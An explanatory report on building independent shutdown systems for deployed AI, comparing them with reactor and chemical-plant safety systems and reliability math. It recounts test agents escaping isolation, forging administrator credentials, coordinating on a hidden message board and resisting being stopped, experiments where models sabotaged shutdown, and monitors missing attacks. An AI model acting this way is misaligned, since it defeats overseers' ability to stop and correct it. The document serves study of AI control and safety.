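# Independent systems for disabling one's own deployed AI

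## What a separate disabling system is

A disabling system is equipment, software or people that an organisation keeps separate from an AI it has deployed, and that can stop the AI without its cooperation. The AI may serve customers, work inside the organisation or steer a machine. Newspapers and legislators mostly call this a kill switch, and in 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act. The idea is much older. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the version that refineries and chemical plants use, a layer of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

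It is not obvious that a company running an AI on its own servers needs a separate disabling system, since it can turn the servers off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer also thinks that such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

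Unplugging a cable does less when the AI's activity has spread to other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, and an incident in July 2026 shows the difference. Agents (AI models with tools that let them act on computers) that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but the agents kept running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were still working their way into OpenAI's internal networks on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

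The ordinary controls may also fail for the same reason as the AI. On that same July 19, the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI did begin stopping the runs that day. But an administrator can usually change the control tools on a cluster, so if an operator's only means of stopping the agents had been inside the cluster, the agents could have disabled it. Such a control would not be independent. A disabling system is independent if whatever makes the AI or its ordinary controls fail does not also make the disabling system fail.

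Some AIs also do work that cannot simply stop. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for AI safety, lists the handover of critical tasks such as driving among the things that make shutdown hard. If the AI steering a car at speed loses power, the car keeps moving. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions, that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI but still be unable to stop it in practice, because it has no other way of doing the work.

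### The five steps of a stop

Sienicki and Sienicki break an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, adds the question of how to verify that the intervention worked. Intervening also has two parts, since a command can fail to arrive, or arrive and have no effect. If understanding is counted as part of deciding, there are five steps: detect the trouble, decide to stop the AI, send the command, act on it, and confirm that the AI has stopped. An organisation can keep each step separate from the AI or let the AI share in it.

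| Step | Shared with the AI | Separate from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The AI's own logs and explanations raise the alarm | Instruments that the AI cannot alter, such as meters on power or network traffic, raise it |
| Decide | The AI decides, or staff who know only what it tells them | People or fixed rules decide, with their own information and the authority to act |
| Send | The order travels through networks and accounts that the AI also uses | The order has its own line and its own credentials |
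| Act | The AI receives the order and ends its own work | A breaker, a network switch or an account system cuts off what the AI needs |
| Confirm | The AI reports that it has stopped | Someone inspects the machines, accounts and traffic |

A disabling system can fail because of one shared step even if its other four are separate, and detection is easy to share without noticing. After the July incident, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work, and alerts staff to danger. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that this monitor would have called in the security team more than a day before the breach. But the monitor still depends on text that the agents themselves write. Monitors also miss attacks. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 purpose-built simulated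 attacks, running each one ten times, the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time.

Someone must be responsible for deciding to disable the AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that they describe an authority to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems but don't name anyone to exercise it. Someone inside the companies may well hold that authority, but outsiders can't tell. Sending the command also requires access to the system. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system.

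Stopping an AI can mean suspending it or deleting it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish an off-switch, which suspends the AI and stores its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and current state, from a kill switch, which deletes the AI permanently. They argue that reversible suspension could be adequate for safety in almost every relevant scenario. A disabling system, as defined here, only needs to suspend the AI. It can act on anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a wider shutdown may cause more collateral disruption.

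People forget the confirmation step. In early July, two weeks before the final alarm, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage in an internal software service that the agents had been using as an improvised message board. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board and had regained access to the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed the messaging in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know what it meant, so they had no reason to check whether it had ended.

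### Failing to stop, and stopping for nothing

Perez uses the red button beside an escalator to show that even the simplest stopping system can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Nothing suggests that the button was broken. But a stopping system includes the people who must use it, so this was a failure on demand, meaning that the system did not act when it was needed. Engineers usually state this risk as the probability that the system will fail to act in a real emergency.

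The opposite error is an unwanted trip, a shutdown when nothing was wrong. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered conspicuous signs only after an escalator snagged a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Leaving the buttons unpublicised had reduced unwanted trips but made failure on demand more likely, and AI operators face the same trade-off. OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity behind an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule accepts some unwanted trips, because staff must pause the activity even if they are still unsure. Half an hour may be too long, given how fast agents can act.

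Disabling systems usually exist to deal with a loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues found that people use the term for anything from a permanent end of human oversight to a temporary departure from intended behaviour. The core idea is that an AI acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot correct. For AI working inside its developer's own organisation, Carlucci and colleagues add a time limit, under which people have lost control if they can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company with a working power switch can therefore lose control by noticing the problem too late.

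### Four things that resemble it

The approach most similar to a separate disabling system is training the AI itself to accept shutdown. Researchers call this disposition corrigibility, and Song and colleagues treat it as a separate line of research from off-switches. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* goes further and proposes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. The AI would be kept inside two nested enclosures with an off-switch between them. An AI too weak to break out of the inner enclosure would do useful work, its secondary goal, while one strong enough to break out would switch itself off. Conitzer presents this as a failsafe to add to other safety techniques and acknowledges that it may not work as intended.

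All such schemes depend on the AI's own motives, and the evidence on those is mixed. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the comparable figure was about 16%. Perez concludes that the experiments show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. A disabling system is meant for cases where training has failed to make the AI accept shutdown.

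A stop button that the AI's own software handles is easy to mistake for a separate disabling system, because both look the same to the person pressing them. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the program around it, which holds the accounts and acts on that output. A stop command sent to the model is one more input for it to process, whereas revoking the program's credentials or cutting its connection takes effect whatever the model produces.

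The published distinction between internal and external kill switches is different from the one drawn here. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) call a switch internal if it modifies the agent itself (its weights, its standing instructions or the software that runs it), which takes privileged access. An external switch works only through the agent's surroundings, such as the web pages it reads. Lee and colleagues tested external switches made of text planted in web pages. Such a switch can fail because the agent never sees the text, or because it reads the text and carries on. In their tests, whether an agent halted was a matter of chance and varied greatly with the model. An external switch can therefore still need the AI's cooperation, whereas cutting the power works without it as long as the cutoff reaches the system.

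*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ordinary controls that operators of cloud AI platforms have: slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a version of a model, and terminating the platform. These can stop an AI without its consent and are sensible to try first. They become a disabling system only if the organisation can still use them when its normal consoles, accounts and staff fail. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Scribner, the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That addresses the worry that an agent might not comply, but leaves open whether a fault in the platform could disable the agent's controls and the kill switch together.

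Sabotage by a rival can have the same physical effect as any of these, but it serves the rival's purpose. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the "intervention owner", the party with technical control over a kill switch, may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI, so a stop is not hostile just because an outsider controls the switch. A system counts as a means of disabling one's own AI if the organisation responsible for the AI arranged or accepted it and can call on it.

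### Five cases

A stop command that the AI processes itself fails the definition at the fourth step, even if the AI reliably obeys it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If an AI obeys every order to stop, anyone who can reach it can trigger an unwanted shutdown.

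A cloud provider that can cut the power counts as a separate disabling system for the machines in its own buildings. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, describes this kind of stop in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), where he says whoever deployed an agent can halt it by denying it computing resources. When the provider cuts the power, the last steps are well separated from the AI, but the first two may not be if the provider learns of trouble only from reports run by the customer's own AI.

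A separate team with its own credentials qualifies as a separate disabling system if those credentials come from somewhere the AI cannot reach. In July the agents at OpenAI obtained a signing key and forged administrator credentials for the internal software service they had been exploiting. A stop team that drew its logins from a service like that would have been separate only on the organisation chart.

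A second AI told to stop the first is a disabling system if it can act without the first AI's cooperation, for example by revoking accounts or shutting down machines. If it can only send messages, it can only ask the first AI to stop. Even with the power to act, it may not be independent. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. A second AI with that weakness might help the first instead of stopping it.

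A foreign state's attack on the data centre may stop the AI more thoroughly than any of the others, but it is not a disabling system, because the organisation cannot trigger it, test it beforehand or call it off. If the attackers get in by seizing the organisation's own disabling system, that is subversion. The organisation then has to decide whether to restart an AI that it may no longer be able to stop.

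## What makes a shutdown system independent

Nuclear and chemical engineers have worked on independence for decades, and they treat it as a matter of degree. No two safeguards in one plant are completely separate, so engineers ask what the two share and whether a fault there could disable both. For example, the CANDU, a Canadian reactor design, has two complete shutdown systems in addition to its everyday controls.

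A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Shutting it down usually means putting a neutron absorber into the core. *Safety Systems* (2009), a course text on reactor safety, describes how the two shutdown systems in a CANDU reactor do this. One has 26 or 28 absorbing rods hanging above the core on cables. When their clutches release, the rods fall in, and springs speed them up over the first few feet. The other uses pressurised helium to push a solution of gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, through perforated tubes into the moderator, the heavy water around the fuel channels. Either system can stop the reactor alone. After a large break in the cooling pipes, the accident that calls for the fastest response, either system has to start taking effect in about a second.

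### Why one shutdown system became two

The earliest CANDU reactors had a single shutdown system. *The Origins & Evolution of the Second Shutdown System* (Brooks, 2001), by a former chief engineer of AECL, the company that designed the CANDU, recounts how that changed. The Pickering A station could both drain the moderator from its core and drop rods into it, because draining alone was too slow for some accidents in such a large core. The designers had duplicated only one of the five steps of a stop, the acting step. A single set of electronics triggered both mechanisms, so a fault there could have kept the drain valves from opening and the rods from dropping.

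Canada's regulator made the Pickering designers analyse every accident as if the shutdown system had failed. In their analysis, the surge in power ended only when the core broke apart, though Brooks calls the work somewhat speculative because there were few relevant experiments. At the next station, Bruce A, the top of the reactor formed part of the containment boundary, so a core breaking apart was more worrying. The designers proposed a second, independent shutdown system that would respond only to neutron signals. The regulator refused to accept a partial backup and required any second system to handle every accident that the first one covered. In return, the designers could assume that one of the two would work, provided it was the less effective one for the accident being analysed. According to GlobalSpec's listing of the Canadian standard for shutdown systems, reactors licensed for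 construction after January 1, 1977 had to have two independent systems unless the regulator approved an exception.

### The kinds of separation

Physical separation keeps one fire, flood or flying turbine blade from destroying two safeguards. The design rules of the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, allow separation by distance, barriers or, against flooding, a difference in height. In a CANDU reactor, the cables and instruments of the two shutdown systems, one using rods and the other injection, are in widely separated parts of the plant. The rod system is much closer to the normal controls. *Safety Systems* explains that three separate cable routes would be almost impossible to fit into the building, so the rod system's cables may run with those of the normal controls, and the neutron detectors of these two systems may be close together. The injection system's detectors must be on the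 opposite side of the reactor. A fire in the main control room could therefore damage both the control computers and parts of the rod system. The rods would very likely still drop, because their clutches need power to hold them up, and if they did not, the injection system would still be intact.

Electrical separation stops a fault from travelling along a wire. Some connection to the main control room is hard to avoid, because operators there want to monitor the injection system and fire it by hand. CANDU designers typically put a one-way optical link in the line. The CNSC lets a safety system share instruments with ordinary control if the designers can justify it, but only the sensor and its amplifier, and the designers must isolate the signal so that a failure on the control side cannot spread. The two shutdown systems also draw on separate emergency diesels, cooling water and compressed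 air. The British safety regulator, HSE, counts every such utility that a protection system needs as part of that system.

A safeguard is functionally separate if it does its job whatever the other systems are doing. Koclas explains in lecture notes on the CANDU reactor that neither shutdown system depends on any action by the normal controls, and that analysts must show that each can stop the reactor even when part of that shutdown system is broken. For the rods, they assume that the two most effective of the 28 stay out of the core, and for the injection system, that the best of its six lines has failed. The CNSC adds that operators must have no way to prevent an automatic shutdown once it has started. A safety system must also survive the event it is meant to handle, which is hard because a pipe that bursts inside the core can damage the guides that the rods fall through.

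Using separate design teams makes it less likely that two shutdown systems will contain the same mistake. *CANDU Safety* (2001) describes shutdown logic that different groups of people programmed in different languages. For a later version of the reactor, *Electrical, Control and Information Systems in the Enhanced CANDU 6* (de Grosbois, Raiskums and Soulard, 2011) adds different hardware vendors and compilers. Separation matters most for software, since two copies of one program contain the same bugs. It is limited, though, because AECL designed the whole reactor and both teams presumably shared its understanding of how accidents unfold. HSE also considers maintenance staff and procedures. A technician who miscalibrates an instrument on one system may well do the same on the other.

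The last kind of separation is in operating principle, which engineers call diversity. The first system's rods entered the core from above, so the Bruce designers ran the second system's tubes in from the side. They considered horizontal rods, but an accident in the core could have disabled those in the same way as the vertical ones. They also considered sealed tubes of absorbing liquid, but the core would have needed many of them, and the tubes would have absorbed neutrons during normal operation. They chose to inject the liquid directly into the moderator, which took only a few tubes. Identical backups offer less protection, as operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey learned in 1983 when both of a reactor's trip breakers failed to open. But diversity also has drawbacks. The CNSC warns that it can add complexity or bring in less reliable equipment, and cleaning the absorber out of the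 moderator after an injection takes almost two days.

The two CANDU systems still have some things in common. Both act inside the same core and moderator, where a burst pipe could damage both the injection nozzles and the rod guides. They also mostly respond to the same symptoms. According to *CANDU Safety*, each system has two different trip signals for each accident where practical, but the signals differ between the two systems in only a few cases. The CNSC allows for this overlap. Each safety system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, so two fully independent systems would fail together less than once in a million. For shutdown as a whole, the CNSC asks only for less than once in 100,000, because the two means "may not be completely independent".

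### Keeping protection apart from control

Chemical plants face the same problem, and two international standards guide them. IEC 61508 covers safety systems built from electronics and software in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. The current edition of the main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). The final vote on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. This edition adds requirements on how independent the people who check a system's safety must be.

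The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless they build the control system to the safety standard as well. The two systems may still share a valve or a sensor if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. But a fault in a shared part can both cause an emergency and block the response to it. If a shared valve sticks open, for example, the pressure rises and the safety system cannot close the valve to stop it.

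Some smaller requirements are just as relevant to AI. Someone with programming access to the ordinary software must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Operators need a manual stop that bypasses the logic solver, the computer that decides when to trigger a shutdown. Once the safety system has put the plant in a safe state, the plant must stay there until someone resets it.

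The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives five reasons, taken from the standard, for separating a plant's safety system from its control system. One is to prevent shared failures. Engineers also change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety functions. It makes the safety system easier to validate and secure, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

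In practice, plants are moving away from full separation of control and protection. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs. In older plants, the two systems often came from different suppliers and had no connection. Later designs added a simple data link, then a common network, then a common workstation from which engineers program both. A few plants now run both systems on the same computer. Integrated designs can meet the standard, but the same people may end up building, modifying and maintaining both systems. Cyber risk also grows with each connection, as the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers showed.

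The standards grade each safety function, such as closing a particular valve when the pressure reaches a set limit, by safety integrity level.

| Safety integrity level | Average failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

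Engineers set the level by working out how much the function must reduce the risk. If a tank would burst once in 100 years without protection, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years, the function has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, which calls for level 2. Level 4 functions are rare, and the standard advises designers who find they need one to consider changing the process instead. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Before building the system, engineers must also specify the safe state, the response time, the interval between tests and the highest acceptable rate of unwanted trips.

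An ordinary control system that does not meet the standard can only be credited with reducing risk by less than a factor of ten. People are not much more reliable. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. So a shutdown that waits for one person's decision will typically fall short of even level 1, however good the equipment is.

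### Tests and votes

A disabling system is idle nearly all the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until someone tests or needs the system. Suppose that hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and that technicians test the system every τ years and repair what they find. The chance that the system is broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the probability of failure on demand as the average of this chance over the interval between tests, which is about λτ/2.

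With a fault rate of 0.02 a year and a yearly test, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If nobody tests the system for ten years, the average rises to about 0.09, and the chance that it is broken at the end of the tenth year is 18%. The same equipment drops from the border of level 2 to the bottom of level 1. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as the system is likely to fail or be needed. By that rule, a disabling system that its owner expects to use once a year needs a test every month or so.

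A test that exercises only part of a shutdown system can miss faults. Operators of a CANDU reactor drop each rod part of the way about once a week and catch it before it enters the core. This shows that the rod is not stuck at the top, but not that it would fall all the way. They test the injection valves one at a time, and fire the whole injection system only before a long shutdown, when the clean-up will not delay a restart. For chemical plants, HSE wants the whole chain tested at suitable intervals, under the conditions of a real trip where that is safe.

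Engineers can also use several channels, each with its own sensor and logic, and combine their outputs by vote. Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing to signal a shutdown in an emergency and a 0.01 chance of signaling one at a moment when nothing is wrong. If the channels fail independently, the voting rule determines which error becomes rarer.

| Voting rule | Failure on demand | Unwanted trip |
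|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, either one trips | 0.0001 | about 0.02 |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Three channels, any two trip | about 0.0003 | about 0.0003 |

When either channel can trip the system, a failure on demand requires both to fail, so the chance is 0.01 × 0.01. When both must agree, one failure is enough, and the chance is about 0.02. The chance of an unwanted trip is about 0.02 in the first arrangement and 0.01 × 0.01 in the second. Two-out-of-three voting makes both failures on demand and unwanted trips less likely than a single channel does. It fails if any two channels fail, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01. Each CANDU shutdown system uses this rule, which also lets technicians test one channel without shutting down the reactor. When they know that a channel is broken, they usually set it to call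 for a trip until they have repaired it. Either of the other two can then trip the reactor alone, so unwanted trips are more likely until the repair is finished.

These figures are slightly too good if technicians test both channels on the same day, because hidden faults then build up in both over the same period. The average failure probability for "either one trips" rises by a third, to about 0.00013. Common-mode failure, in which two or more safeguards fail from one shared cause, can raise it far more.

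Unwanted trips can make a plant less safe as well as less profitable. Early British gas-cooled reactors had a last-resort system that blew boron dust into the core. Operators could use it only once, because nobody could get all the dust out. *Safety Systems* argues that such a "doomsday" system is not obviously safe, because operators will hesitate to use it and may disable it if they fear it will go off by mistake. An AI company would have the same problem if its only disabling system permanently deleted its models.

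### What carries over to AI

Physical and electrical separation carry over well from industrial plants to AI. A breaker cuts the power to a server much as it does to a pump, and an organisation can give its disabling system separate machines, power and network lines. Functional separation matters more for AI than for a refinery because AI agents may seek programming access, which a refinery's control system does not do. OpenAI's agents sought and obtained such access in July. Functional separation for an AI therefore depends largely on accounts and permissions.

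AI operators can also use diverse shutdown methods. Cutting power, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials work on different principles, so a fault in one need not affect the others. But if all of them depend on an alert from the same monitor, they share a single point of failure, as the shutdown mechanisms at Pickering A did.

Separate teams are hard to keep independent. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in how people do their jobs can gradually erode the independence of safeguards without any single failure. The AI may also do some of a team's work. If it writes code for the company's monitoring tools, it is helping to design the system meant to stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI can be both the controller and the thing under control.

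The arithmetic applies least well to AI. It holds only if faults arise at random and have nothing to do with the emergency. That is a reasonable assumption for a reactor, which does not model its shutdown system or adapt to it. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis works best on systems that behave predictably and do not learn, and HSE's guidance already treats a learning system in direct control of a chemical process as novel. An AI that needs to be stopped may have interfered with the system meant to stop it. Suppose that in one emergency out of ten, the AI blocks the disabling system minutes before it is needed. The probability of failure on demand is then at least 0.1, even if the equipment alone would fail only once in 10,000 demands, and monthly tests will not reveal the problem.

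This also limits what a company can prove. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, it needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. It could run that many on a power cutoff, which works the same way in a test as in an emergency, but not on a capable AI's resistance, because those tests would have to resemble a real loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues decided against a numerical risk estimate partly because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no record to estimate from. A safety integrity level for an AI's disabling system would therefore describe the equipment but provide little information about the AI.

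A nuclear reactor has a known safe state, with the chain reaction stopped, the pressure low and the temperature at about 100°C or less. Someone still has to keep cooling the fuel, which gives off about 6% of full power just after shutdown. For an AI, the safe state depends on its job. A chatbot can go offline, but a machine in motion may need a simpler controller to take over, as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers following IEC 61511 also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels venting into the same flare. Similarly, a company that can safely stop any one of its AI agents may be unable to safely stop all of them at once.

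## Why two safeguards can fail together

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01, as in the voting rules above, gives the chance that two safeguards both fail only if their failures are independent. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first already has. If a fire in one cable room would burn through the wiring of both, that second probability may be close to one, and the backup adds very little. Because of common-mode failures like this, any very small failure probability is suspect until someone has looked for shared causes.

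### The size of the shared part

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both safeguards at once, and the rest strike each one separately. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that disables both. Shared causes then disable both safeguards with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so the probability that both fail this way is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, almost eleven times the 0.0001 we would get by treating all failures as independent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from shared causes.

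Halving β while keeping two safeguards would lower the total from 0.00108 to 0.00059. Adding a third safeguard exposed to the same shared causes would lower it only to 0.00100, so reducing β may be the better investment.

A shared cause of failure also limits how much protection extra layers can add. Suppose that each of an organisation's layers has a 10% chance of failing for its own reasons, and that there is also a 1% chance of an event that would disable them all, such as the loss of a login system they share. The chance that every layer fails is then at least 1%, however many layers like these the organisation adds.

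| Layers | Failure on demand without the shared cause | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The fourth layer may cost as much as the second, but it achieves almost nothing.

The model's weak point is the value of β. Engineers can estimate it for valves and breakers from records of past failures, but AI companies have hardly any such records for their disabling systems. A β of 0.1 is reasonable as an example, but it isn't based on measurements.

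### Two breakers at Salem

At the Salem plant, two trip breakers were in series on the power supply that held up the reactor's control rods, so the rods would drop if either one opened. On February 22, 1983, operators were starting the reactor and had reached 20% power when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the operators had seen the water level dropping and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

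The operators' quick reaction hid the fault. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor and missed the breaker failure, although the plant's computer data showed it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The staff restarted the reactor. Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor by hand. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls this the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

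Both breakers had the same kind of latch, which should have released when the protection system cut the current to a coil, but both latches stuck. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance, and notes that the agency had already warned plants about closely related breaker problems. A staff member said at a meeting recorded in NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) that nobody had tested how long such breakers last.

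The manual trip worked because each breaker had a second coil, which opened it when current was supplied instead of removed. The operators' switch used both coils, but Salem had connected the automatic signal only to the first. The NRC made plants with this design connect the automatic signal to the second coil too, and test each mechanism separately.

The NRC analysis also contains a real counterpart to the beta factor. Its model of the plant gives the first breaker train a 0.0015 chance of failing, and the second a 0.19 chance once the first has failed, so the chance that both fail is about 0.00028. If the two failures were independent, with a 0.0015 chance each, that figure would be about 0.000002, more than 100 times lower.

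After Salem, the NRC staff proposed changing the agency's rule on failed shutdowns to require more diversity. The final 1984 rule requires pressurised-water reactors to have equipment that starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine if a shutdown fails. This equipment must have a different design from the trip system, all the way from the sensors to the final device. For reactors of Salem's make, this equipment limits the damage from a failed shutdown but does not add another way to drop the rods.

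### Twenty-seven programs

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so engineers who want a backup with different bugs must write it separately. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the computer takes the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of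 a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in what the programmers knew. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle they form could be 180 degrees as well as zero. A common education does not seem to explain the shared mistakes, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed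 all involved programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the same mistakes as the students.

Voting greatly reduced failures in the experiment, even though people have often cited the experiment as a reason not to use diverse software. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a system of three programs voting failed on about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the voting system would have failed on only about 0.0001%.

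Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students attacked the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had followed no proper development method, that the problem was too small and that the testing was inadequate. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two quite different faults can make programs give wrong answers on the same input. They also pointed out that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, while theirs was six, and that it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

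The critics were right that the programs were small, at about 1,000 lines or fewer, and that students are not professional engineers. Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other programs. But UCLA's papers contained no test of independence. NASA later ran one in an experiment with 20 programs from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported that these programs did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

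### Some inputs are hard for everyone

It may seem odd that programmers who never meet should write programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two programs picked independently will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system meets in use, this gives

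chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer from simple multiplication. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example. 99% of the time, a system receives an easy input that every program handles correctly. The rest of the time, it receives one of four harder inputs. A single program fails with a probability of 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with a probability of 0.000034, but the correct figure is 0.0037. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time, even though neither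 was copied from the other.

Adding programs helps less than one would expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the system needs seventeen. In another example, there are a few inputs on which at least half of all programs fail. Adding programs does not make the majority vote reliable on those inputs, so the system's failure probability never falls below five in a million. Eckhardt and Lee assumed these distributions to illustrate the theory, since nobody had measured θ for a real task.

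This shared cause is different from the one at Salem, where an inspector could have found the worn latches by opening both breakers. Two programs may have no part in common and still fail together because the problem they both have to solve is difficult.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A company that uses one AI to monitor another faces the same problem as the advocates of N-version programming. It might hope that a model from a different developer will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

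| Question set | Same wrong answer if chosen at random | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 13% | 42% |
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 33% | 60% |

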